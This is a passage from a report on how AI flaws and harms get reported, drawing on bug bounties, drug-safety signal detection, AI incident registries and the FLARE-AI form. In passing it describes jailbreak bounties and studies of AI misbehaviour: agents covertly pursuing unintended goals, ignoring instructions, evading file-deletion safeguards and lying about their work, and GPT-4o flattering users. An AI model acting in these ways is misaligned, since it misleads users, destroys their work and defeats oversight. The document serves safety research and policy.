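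On 26 October curl changed its rules again. Researchers must now report flaws of low or medium severity in public, on GitHub, and only serious ones go through the private channel. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) explains how anyone can help judge whether a report describes a real vulnerability and how serious it is. He hopes more people will share the work, though he doesn't expect each report to take less of it. People with AI tools were already searching each fix for mistakes once curl announced it, and he would rather they did so before the release.

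Attackers can read the public reports too, and will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Stenberg accepts this for minor flaws, which made up over 90 percent of submissions in recent years. Someone could also publish a serious flaw by mistake, but he says researchers almost never understate a finding.

He would have liked to dismiss the least serious reports, but he can't, because a reporter whom curl turns down can appeal to have the flaw listed in CVE, a worldwide catalogue of vulnerabilities. In effect, anyone with an AI tool can force curl's small team to make a decision on a trivial flaw.

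An AI developer could copy the public part of this system for some flaws, such as a tutoring mode that students can switch off. Doing so would be a bad idea for a jailbreak that reveals how to make a pathogen, because the model may remain vulnerable for months while engineers work on a fix.

### Google's pause

Google's open-source bug bounty, which began in 2022, pays for reports of flaws in software such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of "product vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in the code itself that could harm users of products built with it. Google said that a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", had swamped its engineers and the outside maintainers who help to review reports (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). In March Google had already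 warned about invented bugs and low-impact findings in AI-generated reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested. Google is still handling reports that arrived before October, and it may accept some flaws that affect its cloud products through another bounty. It also still pays people for security improvements to its open-source projects, where they can't profit as easily from a guess because they have to write a working fix. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

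Google has kept paying for reports but changed its rewards. SecurityWeek reports that some rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser have fallen to a tenth of their previous value, while a complete attack on the browser can still earn $250,000. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) interprets the changes as steering researchers towards complex flaws that AI is less able to find. Google expects its total payouts to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, has paused submissions.

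### Was money the cause?

It is unclear from curl's experience whether payment attracts bad reports and whether ending it gets rid of them. Reports fell as soon as the rewards stopped, but curl changed its reporting platform on the same day, and Stenberg thought this might explain part of the drop. Within weeks of curl's return to HackerOne, volume was climbing again with no money on offer.

The 2025 surge is also hard to attribute to money alone. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. The other projects' report volumes stayed mostly flat or fell slightly in the year curl's rose sharply. If payment alone caused a surge in AI-written reports, those projects should have had one too. Stenberg still suspects that money was a big part of the explanation, but he doesn't know why curl was affected more than the others. One possible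 reason is that curl is better known.

The quality of reports to curl improved after the payments ended, but AI tools were also getting much better at finding real flaws in early 2026. Google's reporters had access to the same improved tools and could still earn money, yet most of what they sent was invalid. Better tools therefore don't guarantee better reports, which makes it slightly more likely that removing the reward helped curl. The comparison is rough because Google has published no confirmation rate for these reports, its bounty covers many projects, and it may be stricter about what it calls valid.

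Google began offering rewards for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023 and received over 140 reports in the first year. Brown and Jaycox say that about one in six led the product team to make a change, about the same share as in Google's other bounties. This is close to curl's rate in its better years. A designer should therefore expect most reports to lead to no change even when a paid channel works well, and shouldn't treat a confirmation rate of 15 percent as a sign of failure.

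In a more controlled example, Anthropic invited people to try to break a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a new set of filters. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, or about 16 hours each, and none succeeded, so Anthropic didn't have to pay the full prize. The clear target made claims easier to check, because a jailbreak that answered only six questions had plainly not won. The test had no unpaid group for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effort the prize attracted.

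Google pays far more per report at its live hacking events, where researchers gather to look for flaws in chosen products. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an event in June produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report. Two later events paid about $5,000 per report. By comparison, the AI reports that Google received in the year from October 2023 earned an average of about $360. Selecting researchers may account for some of this difference, but so may the choice of targets, since a flaw in a cloud service used by large companies is worth more than most chatbot bugs.

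Payment seems to work best when success is easy to check and hard to fake, as with the ten forbidden questions or a working attack on a browser. It works badly when a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a report that is merely plausible. Most reports about a model's everyday behaviour are closer to the second kind, so an AI company would be wise to accept them from everyone without paying by default, then reward the few that turn out to be important at its own discretion. This would give people less reason to submit careless reports, but it would do little for a researcher who needs to know in advance that they will be paid.

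Some of the money should also go to the people who read the reports. Stenberg asks companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but says he doesn't expect them to. OpenAI can offer $172,000 for one report and hire enough engineers to handle the rest. A volunteer group that offered even small rewards for reporting AI flaws could attract more reports than its members could read, and better reports would take more work to handle.

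## What drug safety shows about letting patients report

Drug regulators have taken unpaid reports from the public for decades, in the US since the 1960s. They can do this partly because, unlike the volunteers at curl, they don't try to confirm every report. They collect reports of suspected harm, look for patterns and investigate the patterns that stand out. Specialists call this spontaneous reporting, because people choose to send the reports rather than being asked for them in a planned study.

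### From a patient's suspicion to a signal

An adverse drug reaction is a harmful, unintended effect of a drug taken at a normal dose. Rare reactions often appear only after a drug goes on sale, when far more people take it than took part in its trials.

Suppose a Dutch woman's heart starts racing a week after she begins a new tablet. She can report it through a web form to the Netherlands Pharmacovigilance Centre Lareb, which accepts reports from anyone. According to *Pharmacovigilance Data as a Trigger to Identify Antimicrobial Resistance*, Lareb codes each report with terms from a standard medical dictionary, so that it can count different descriptions of the same complaint together. A qualified assessor reviews the report, and Lareb then shares it with European and worldwide databases. *A prediction model‐based algorithm for computer‐assisted database screening of adverse drug reactions*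 describes how assessors have traditionally read the reports one by one and taken anything that might be new to a weekly scientific meeting.

They are looking for signals, which are pieces of information that suggest a new link between a drug and a reaction, or a new aspect of a known link, and are convincing enough to check. Lareb sends its signals to the Dutch regulator, which can act alone or refer the matter to a European committee (*A national pharmacovigilance centre perspective on pandemic preparedness*).

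So far nobody has had to prove that the tablet caused the racing heart. The woman may have been anxious or drinking more coffee. Any proof would come later, from her medical history, what else she was taking, whether the symptom stopped when she stopped the tablet, and studies of other patients. She could not have reported anything if Lareb had asked her for proof at the start.

The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, can't investigate every report either. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) describes how the agency sorted them at the time. It gave priority for clinical assessment to reports of deaths, reports about children or pregnant women, reports containing certain alarming terms, and reports of serious reactions to new drugs. Reports of other serious reactions to established drugs first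 had to pass a statistical filter.

### The proportional reporting ratio

One such filter is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 are about one drug, and a regulator wants to know whether that drug causes fainting.

| | Reports that name fainting | Reports that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

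The ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Fainting appears in 30 of 1,000 reports about this drug (3 percent) and in 200 of 99,000 reports about all the others (about 0.2 percent). The ratio is about 14.9, so fainting is roughly 15 times as common in reports about this drug as in reports about other drugs.

Avery and colleagues counted a result as a statistical signal if there were at least three reports, the ratio was above 2, and the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval was at least 1. They also adjusted the ratio to make it more stable when numbers are small. They calculated how many reports they would expect if the drug were like all the others, then added 0.5 to both the actual and the expected number before dividing. In the fainting example, where the expected number is about 2, this lowers the ratio to about 12. The adjustment has a much larger effect on a single report where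 the expected number is 0.02, lowering the ratio from 50 to about 3.

The ratio can stay high even if many reports are mistaken. If 10 of the 30 people who blamed the drug had really fainted from the heat, the unadjusted ratio would still be about 10, and 26 of the 30 would have to be wrong to bring it below 2. If a third of the fainting reports for every drug were wrong, the ratio would not change, because both shares would shrink by the same proportion. A drug regulator can therefore often wait for a pattern to appear instead of paying someone to find out which reports are wrong, as a bug bounty must.

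This works only if the mistakes are spread fairly evenly among drugs, and they may not be. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* (Berrewaerts, Delbecque and colleagues, 2016) says that after a Dutch television programme about statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, patients temporarily sent in more reports about them while professionals reported as usual. Lawyers and campaigns can have a similar effect. People also commonly blame a drug for the illness it treats. Avery and colleagues found a statistical signal linking diazepam to muscle spasms, which doctors prescribe it to relieve. More reports of the same kind would make that false signal look stronger.

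The ratio also doesn't measure how often a drug causes harm, because the 1,000 in the example counts reports, not people taking the drug. If a million people take it, 30 reports might mean 30 people fainted, or 600 if only one in 20 reported it. A higher ratio doesn't mean a higher risk either. A second drug could have the same number of users and the same 30 reports of fainting, but 3,000 reports in total because it also causes rashes and nausea. Its ratio would be only about 5, so it would look less suspicious even though it has more side effects.

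Real figures can mislead in the same way. Gong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-induced male infertility*, searched the US database and found a ratio of 357 for the chemotherapy drug vinblastine, from 15 reports, and 73 for finasteride, which treats hair loss and enlarged prostates, from 469 reports. These ratios are useful mainly for deciding what to investigate first. They don't show that vinblastine is five times as likely as finasteride to make a man infertile.

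### How patients gained the right to report

The UK set up its reporting system, the Yellow Card scheme, in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster. At first it was for doctors. In 1983, after the arthritis drug benoxaprofen was withdrawn, an official working party considered letting patients report too. It decided against this and advised patients to see their doctors, in the hope that the doctors would report.

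The scheme began accepting reports from pharmacists in 1997 and from nurses, midwives and health visitors in 2002. In 2003 patients could report through a telephone helpline, but few did, and critics objected that patients still couldn't report directly to the regulator. A pilot that began in January 2005 let them do so and brought in more than 650 reports by September. The regulator found these reports useful and opened the scheme to patients nationwide that autumn, 22 years after the working party had rejected the idea.

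The US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand began accepting patients' reports of drug side effects in the 1960s, and the Netherlands did so in 2003. In July 2012, patients across the EU gained a general right to report, and countries had to pass those reports on to a central database. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Sienkiewicz, Burzyńska and colleagues, 2021) examined the database's reports on one group of anti-inflammatory painkillers. From 2014 on, patients and their carers supplied about 30 percent of the reports on these drugs each year.

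### What professionals leave out

The 1983 advice relied on doctors to pass on what patients told them, but doctors often don't. Berrewaerts and colleagues summarise a systematic review of the reasons. Some professionals report only severe reactions or never get round to reporting. Others fear ridicule for reporting a mere suspicion, think it's impossible to know whether a drug caused the reaction, or assume that any drug on the market must be safe. In a Swedish study, some people who reported reactions to antidepressants said their doctors hadn't believed them.

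*Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 systematic review of 11 studies. In that review, 11 to 35 percent of the reactions that patients reported did not appear in professionals' voluntary reports, and 6 to 66 percent did not appear in the patients' own medical records.

The second range is too wide to be much use for judging any particular clinic. Doctors may also have been right to leave some reactions out of the records, since some patients will have blamed a drug for an ordinary headache. But even at the bottom of the first range, a system closed to patients would have missed about one in nine of the reactions they noticed.

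Patients under-report too. In a January 2009 survey of 2,028 British adults, only 8.5 percent had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, more than three years after it opened to them. A right to report won't bring in many reports if hardly anyone knows about it, so the designer of an AI channel should probably worry about getting too few reports before worrying about getting too many.

### Patients and professionals compared

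Avery and colleagues compared all the reports that patients and health professionals sent to the Yellow Card scheme from October 2005 to September 2007. Their comparison is the most thorough of its kind. It covers the first two years after the scheme opened to patients nationwide, when any large number of poor reports should have shown up.

| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5,180 | 20,949 |
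| Suspected reactions per report (median) | 3 | 2 |
| Words describing the reaction (median) | 45 | 15 |
| At least one reaction the regulator classed as serious | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Reaction put the patient in hospital | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Reaction was life-threatening | 6.2% | 11.1% |
| Reaction caused death | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Days from reaction to report (median) | 104 | 28 |

Patients' reports named a serious reaction as often as professionals' reports did, although professionals reported more of the worst outcomes. This difference is partly unavoidable, because a patient who dies can't report it and a relative would have to. Patients took much longer to report, but 61 percent of their reports lacked the dates needed to calculate the delay, so the figure of 104 days is uncertain.

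The extra detail in patients' reports was useful. In a sample of reports, Avery and colleagues found that 47 percent of patients described how the reaction had affected them, compared with 12 percent of professionals. Patients wrote about panic, suicidal thoughts, sensations like electric shocks, and being unable to work or see friends. Many also gave evidence about whether the drug had caused the problem. In 26 percent of the sampled reports, the patient said the problem improved after they stopped the drug, and in 7 percent, that it came back when they restarted it.

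The two groups also reported different things. Of the roughly 41,000 different drug-reaction pairs in their reports, only 10.6 percent came from both groups. Some of that gap comes from wording. For the blood pressure drug amlodipine, patients' reports produced a signal for "heart rate irregular" and professionals' reports one for "palpitations". But Avery and colleagues judged about two-thirds of the 649 statistical signals in the patients' reports to be quite distinct from anything in the professionals' reports.

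### Signals gained and lost

Professionals' reports alone produced 1,939 statistical signals. When Avery and colleagues added the patients' reports, the total rose to 2,682. The additions included 47 signals for serious reactions that the official product information didn't mention and that neither group's reports had revealed alone. These signals were possible side effects that still needed confirmation, and Avery and colleagues did not check whether the regulator acted on any of them. At least a few were probably symptoms of the illness being treated, mistaken for effects of the drug.

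Adding patients' reports also made 186 of the professionals' signals disappear, eight of them for serious reactions missing from the product information. This can happen without anyone filing a false report. For example, professionals might mention dizziness in 5 of 100 reports about a drug and in 200 of 9,900 reports about other drugs, a ratio of about 2.5. Patients then send 20 reports about the drug, none mentioning dizziness, and 2,400 about other drugs, 150 of which mention it. The combined ratio falls below 1.5 and the signal disappears, although the professionals' evidence hasn't changed.

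Some of the lost signals may have been good ones. For a sample of them, assessors read the 84 professional reports involved and judged that the drug had probably caused the reaction in 35 percent. For a sample of signals that appeared only after the two sets were combined, they judged the same of 22 percent of professionals' reports and 14 percent of patients'. The samples are small and Avery and colleagues did not test the differences statistically, but I would still run the calculation on each group separately as well as together. That takes very little extra work, and adding reports from the public then need not hide signals from the experts who were already reporting.

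Lareb offers evidence from a later stage, after its staff have assessed the reports. *The contribution of direct patient reported ADRs to drug safety signals* (Van Hunsel and colleagues, 2017) examined all 150 signals that Lareb sent to the Dutch regulator from 2010 to 2015. Patients wrote 26 percent of the 1,691 reports behind those signals. Their reports contributed most to signals about psychiatric reactions and about generic substitution, in which a patient switches to another company's version of the same drug. The study doesn't report how many of the signals Lareb would have missed without patients.

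Two percent of patients' reports contributed to a signal, about half the 3.9 percent rate for professionals' reports. Both rates would be very poor for a bug bounty program, but in drug safety the other 98 percent of patients' reports are still useful because they provide the baseline that makes an unusual pattern noticeable.

### What patients' reports lack

Patients are worse at reporting conditions that need a test or a diagnosis. *Indirect and Direct 65+ Patient Reporting* (Sienkiewicz, Burzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared European reports from patients and professionals about people over 65 who took anti-inflammatory painkillers. Professionals more often reported bleeding in the gut and sudden kidney injury, both known dangers of these drugs. Patients more often reported headaches, pain and drugs that didn't work. The differences were only a few percentage points, but they make sense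 because a person can feel a headache but usually needs a blood test to learn that their kidneys are failing.

Patients' drug safety reports can be about as complete as professionals' reports. Dedefo and colleagues checked 17,897 reports about newer diabetes drugs sent to the UK and Canadian regulators from 2014 to 2023. In Canada, patients and professionals who reported directly each filled in an average of 82 percent of the fields examined. In the UK, patients filled in 80 percent and professionals 82 percent.

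This was an easy test, because the UK data had only four of the fields the researchers wanted, and one of those was complete in every report. Neither country published the time between taking the drug and the reaction, which is among the most useful facts for judging cause. A filled-in field can also be wrong. Dedefo and colleagues cite a Dutch study that used a harder standard, which was whether a report had enough clinical information to assess cause. Patients' reports met it 54 percent of the time and professionals' reports 63 percent, so patients did somewhat worse, but more than a third of the professionals' reports also failed.

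The least complete reports came through drug companies, which must forward the ones they receive. Company reports from Canada had 57 percent of their fields filled in, and those from the UK had 69 percent. In the Dutch study of signals, only 0.2 percent of company reports contributed to a signal. Companies may lose information or never receive it, and the legal duty to forward everything probably adds many weak reports. An AI regulator that relied on developers to forward users' complaints could expect the same problems, and would do better to let users report to it directly.

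An open system with a lax form can collect incomplete and duplicate reports, as the US database shows. In *Real world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system events*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 3,962 reports about an inhaler for lung disease, 85 percent of them from consumers. The patient's age was missing from 43 percent of the reports. Patients who reported directly to the Canadian regulator gave their age 87 percent of the time, so patient reporting doesn't explain the missing ages by itself. Chen and colleagues point out that the US form doesn't require the patient's age. They also had to remove about 3.7 million duplicates from some 22 million records before counting the reports.

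### Where AI is similar

The method should work best for AI problems that are common and that users can notice. Someone who thinks a chatbot worsened her brother's paranoia could describe what happened without having to prove that the chatbot was the cause. Staff would code her description, add it to the other reports and check whether one product received an unusual share of such reports. They would first need a standard vocabulary, so that "it flatters me" and "it agrees with everything" were counted as one problem rather than two smaller ones.

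The Dutch finding about generic substitution is especially encouraging because patients were good at noticing changes when they switched between versions of a drug that were supposed to be equivalent. ChatGPT users did much the same when they complained about the flattering GPT-4o update, which people in OpenAI's trials had liked.

Drug safety also suggests that people will report even when they have only the lowest level of standing, a right to have their report received, and no right to an answer. Avery and colleagues surveyed patients who had used the Yellow Card scheme and received 1,362 usable replies. About 61 percent would have liked feedback on their report and a third had expected it, yet 96 percent said they would report again. These patients were probably keener than most, since they had already reported once and then answered a survey.

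A channel for reporting AI harms would have a problem similar to the one with diazepam. Lonely or depressed people may turn to chatbots for company, so reports linking chatbots to suicidal thoughts would arrive even if the chatbots did no harm. Comparing one chatbot with another would help only if they attracted similar users.

AI developers could do better than drug regulators by calculating the number of reports per million conversations, since they know how many conversations each product has. That wouldn't be a rate of harm, because nobody knows what share of harmed users report, but it would stop a product from looking safer merely because people complain about it in many different ways.

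### Where the comparison fails

Chatbot reports need to be sorted by version, because a developer can change a chatbot overnight, while a drug keeps the same formula for years. Suppose 2 percent of all reports about chatbots mention flattery. One company releases a bad update and withdraws it after three days. It receives 100 reports during those days, 12 of which mention flattery, and 900 in the rest of the month, 18 of which do. For the whole month, 3 percent of the company's reports mention flattery, which is 1.5 times the overall share and too low to count as a signal. For the bad version alone, 12 percent do, which is six times the overall share. Users can't be expected to know which version they used, but a form can ask for the date and time, and the developer can use those to look up the version.

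Dose is even harder to define for a chatbot. A patient can read a drug's dose off the packet. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot might be conversation length, but its behaviour also depends on what the user typed, what it has stored from earlier chats and what hidden instructions a downstream provider gave it. Two people who report the same bad advice may have used the product in such different ways that their reports shouldn't be counted together. Asking reporters to attach the conversation would help a lot, though many would refuse, for good reasons, when it is about their health.

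The ratio is also useful only when the products being compared vary. The Yellow Card data covered about 1,400 drugs, most of which had nothing to do with any particular reaction. Far fewer AI models are in wide use, and developers train them in similar ways. If every popular chatbot flatters its users equally, each will have a ratio of about 1 and none will stand out. The method can find the worst product in a group but not a fault that the whole group shares. To find a shared fault, somebody has to compare the products with a standard, as the Mount Sinai researchers did when they compared ChatGPT Health's advice with physicians' judgements.

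Spontaneous reporting also depends on someone noticing a problem. A patient with a rash knows about the rash and the tablet, but women rejected by a biased hiring tool can't see the bias and would send no reports. An AI regulator would be badly mistaken to take that silence as reassurance. Its reporting form should also have space for researchers' test results, not just personal experiences.

Looking for statistical signals in reports works worst for rare catastrophes. A signal needs at least three reports of the same reaction, which means waiting for the harm to happen three times. That would be unacceptable for a model that can help someone make a pathogen. An early warning from one tester or employee would be a single entry in a database of complaints, with nothing to compare it to. Drug regulators already review some reports without waiting for a pattern. In the UK scheme, a report of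 a death went to a clinical assessor even if it was the only one. A credible report of a dangerous capability should go straight to a specialist in the same way.

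## Public registries for AI flaws and incidents

Drug regulators get reports of side effects from the patients and doctors who noticed them. The largest public registries of AI harm take most of their cases from news reports, so they miss much of what journalists don't cover. Some projects collect first-hand reports, but they also cover only part of the problem, and the most ambitious one is unfinished.

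### How a case gets into a registry

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether it describes an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions. Most were news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. 123 named contributors sent 84 percent of the submissions, usually after happening to read about a case, so in practice the database depends on what a small group of people read.

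Incidents can take time to reach a public registry. In August 2026, Australia's ABC reported that an AI note-taking tool had falsely recorded a patient as using illegal drugs. The AI Incident Database listed the story five weeks later, and in the same week added a 2022 story about a Kansas police officer who used licence-plate cameras to track his wife.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that doesn't need people to submit reports. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The system works in four-day windows, so it may count a later article about an old case as a new case. By December 2026 the OECD listed about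 19,500 incidents and hazards, including a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse.

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects evidence of failures in general-purpose AI. People can write reports by hand or generate them automatically with garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses (garak's *Reporting hits*). AVID grades reports by their evidence, from an "issue", supported by one or a few examples, to a "detection", supported by a measurement that passes a statistical test or other threshold.

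| Registry | How a case enters | Main evidence | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone submits, editors check | News | Harms that nobody has written about |
| OECD monitor | Software collects and sorts articles | News | The same, plus stories its news service doesn't cover |
| AIAAIC Repository (AI incidents and controversies) | Anyone submits | News | Harms that nobody has written about |
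| AVID | Anyone files, by hand or with software | Tests and examples | What happened to people in ordinary use |
| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI systems) | People file a long form | First-hand accounts | Failures with no attacker |

### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six things that must happen before a case appears in a registry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record and pass that record to someone who reports it. The registry then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of all cases passed each step, only one in 64 would reach the registry. Dramatic cases with English-speaking victims reach it much more often than that. The harm from a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a poor country may never be detected.

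*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the three news-based registries. None of the cases included a child's own account. The paper warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably undercounted because they rarely produce a single event to report.

News-based registries sometimes record a harm that is spread across many people. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such case from November 2024, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. But those victims were publishers, who could measure their losses and write about them, while job applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool can do neither.

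Companies could fill some of the gaps, but they seldom do so in public. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. The companies may have reported others elsewhere, since not every safety problem is relevant to investors.

McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, thinks fear of lawsuits is a large part of the explanation, because an honest record of what went wrong is what a plaintiff's lawyer would look for. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, he advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents, because they have done this for ordinary software for decades and it threatens companies less. This may well be the easiest way to begin, but a security registry would not cover problems such as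 flattery or biased hiring.

### Cases that users post themselves

Some first-hand evidence is already public, and a registry can collect it without waiting for anyone to file a report. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers didn't intend. They collected only posts with a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation. From more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, including related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. In some cases, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files and users lost important work, which few newspapers would cover.

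The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold. Publicity alone probably doesn't explain the increase, though wider use of AI agents might. The method depends on what people are willing to post. A programmer may readily post about an agent that lied about its work, but someone who talked to a chatbot about suicide is much less likely to share the transcript.

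### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including public registries, company forms and security agencies. Three allow anonymous reports: the AI Incident Database, Anthropic's vulnerability form and the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps researchers and software companies handle vulnerabilities. Nine can make reports public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and AVID all publish cases but are not among those eight, so a developer may not hear about a flaw reported to one of them.

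The forms range from 7 fields, on OpenAI's bug bounty form, to 53, on MITRE's, but longer forms don't necessarily collect more useful information. Developers said they need to know the model's version and whether the reporter used it through an app, directly, or inside another company's product. Most forms ask for the model's name but neither of these details. Only two ask whether the reporter has made the flaw public or plans to, which affects how quickly the recipient needs to act.

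The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts came from universities, companies, public bodies and nonprofits, mostly in North America and Europe. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted more detail. Academic researchers noted that flattery might look minor for one user but be severe across millions, so the new form asks about harm to individuals and harm to society separately. Other channels could copy this simple way to record harm that has no single clear victim. None of the experts appears to have taken part as an ordinary chatbot user, so such users may still find the form hard to complete.

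### Filling in the FLARE-AI form

FLARE-AI, the form that came out of this work, has eight steps. In the first, the person reporting a flaw states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form doesn't accept the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Possessing such material can be illegal even when it is kept as evidence, so a form that invited people to upload it could get both the sender and the recipient into legal trouble. Some child safety experts suggested also accepting a separate report that names the model but contains no illegal material. Without that report, other developers and registries may never learn about the flaw.

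The answers to the other two questions determine which questions come next on the form. A chatbot whose medical advice gets worse after an hour would count as an incident if somebody had been hurt, and otherwise as a hazard. Questions about attackers appear only if an attacker could use the flaw.

The second step asks for optional contact details and the AI system involved, which can be given as "unknown". Later steps cover the kind of harm, what happened, which policies the flaw may violate, any evidence, and plans to publish. The form requires only six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, and the time. People with more to say can complete up to about 30.

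In the last step, the form suggests developers, security bodies and registries that should receive the report. The person chooses among them and can also download a copy in a format that other organisations' software can read. This would save a lot of work when one jailbreak affects a dozen companies' models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

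Most of FLARE-AI's automatic delivery did not work when it launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the person reporting had to send. The CERT Coordination Center is one of the planned destinations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* says that its experts will review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected.

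FLARE-AI also doesn't format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. It keeps no central store of reports, which protects reporters' privacy and gives hackers less to steal. But if 500 people report the same problem to different places, nobody may notice how many reports there are.

### Pooling reports about one system

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting people affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences with it. An administrator would combine the reports as they arrived and act when the combined reports met a condition set in advance, for example by investigating or asking the developer to withdraw an update.

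Responding to individual reports is different from pooling them to find patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the banks concerned and requires them to respond. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing the database as a whole. The US vaccine safety system, by contrast, pools reports to detect side effects that appear unusually often. These reports helped to show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men. Dai and colleagues think analysts could have found this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start.

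The administrator could be the developer, a business that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government agency. A developer has the best data and can fix the problem, but it can ignore the results or keep them private. An outsider can publish the results but may run out of money. For example, UberCheats, a browser extension that let outsiders check how Uber paid its workers, no longer exists.

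### What pooled reports could have shown in April 2025

Dai and colleagues use the flattering GPT-4o update as their main example. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

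Pooled reports could not have saved much time, because OpenAI noticed the problem within three days. If it normally received 100 complaints about flattery a day, give or take about 10, and the update doubled that, the 200 complaints on Saturday would have been far outside the normal range. OpenAI could then have noticed the problem a day earlier.

An outside registry with fewer reports would have been too slow. If it normally received one complaint about flattery a day and that rate doubled, it would need roughly nine days to collect enough complaints, 18 instead of the expected 9, to make chance an unlikely explanation. By then OpenAI would have withdrawn the update. If the registry checked every day, a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would also produce one about every 20 days, so the administrator needs a stricter test designed for repeated checks.

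Pooling complaints might have helped more before the release. If OpenAI had asked users in its trials to describe anything that worried them, it could have compared their complaints with those of people using the old version, knowing exactly how many people were in each group.

OpenAI already pooled one kind of user feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on ChatGPT's answers. It had added these ratings as a reward in the update's training, which it believes helped make the model more flattering. People often like being agreed with, so a reporting system should ask what went wrong, not whether the user liked the answer, and the developer should be very careful about training a model to reduce the number of reports.

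A slower problem from the same period is the stronger argument for pooling reports. On Reddit, people described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to encourage "spiritual delusions". Many of these had lasted for weeks, so the April update can't fully explain them. Posts about flattery were funny and easy to share, so they spread quickly on X. The Reddit stories were long and personal, and by June 2025 OpenAI had published nothing that explicitly addressed them. A pooled system running since January might have shown such cases building up before the update.

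It could have done so only if relatives were allowed to report, because someone who believes a chatbot has revealed their divine mission is unlikely to complain about it. Dai and colleagues would let the administrator decide who counts as affected, and suggest that for ChatGPT this could include users' families and friends. For this kind of harm, the decision about who has standing probably matters more than the statistics.

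### Reports per what?

A rise in reports can mean that an AI model has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that people have become more likely to report. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs a denominator, a measure of how much people used the model. The proportional reporting ratio from drug safety can't tell them apart because it doesn't measure use.

According to the OECD's website, AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That could be because AI became safer, but it could also be because newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' share prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns of biases in both directions in the AI Incident Database. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but journalists may stop covering a kind of failure once it becomes routine.

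Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in US conversations where people sought support. They tried to find a better estimate of the number of these conversations to use as the denominator.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
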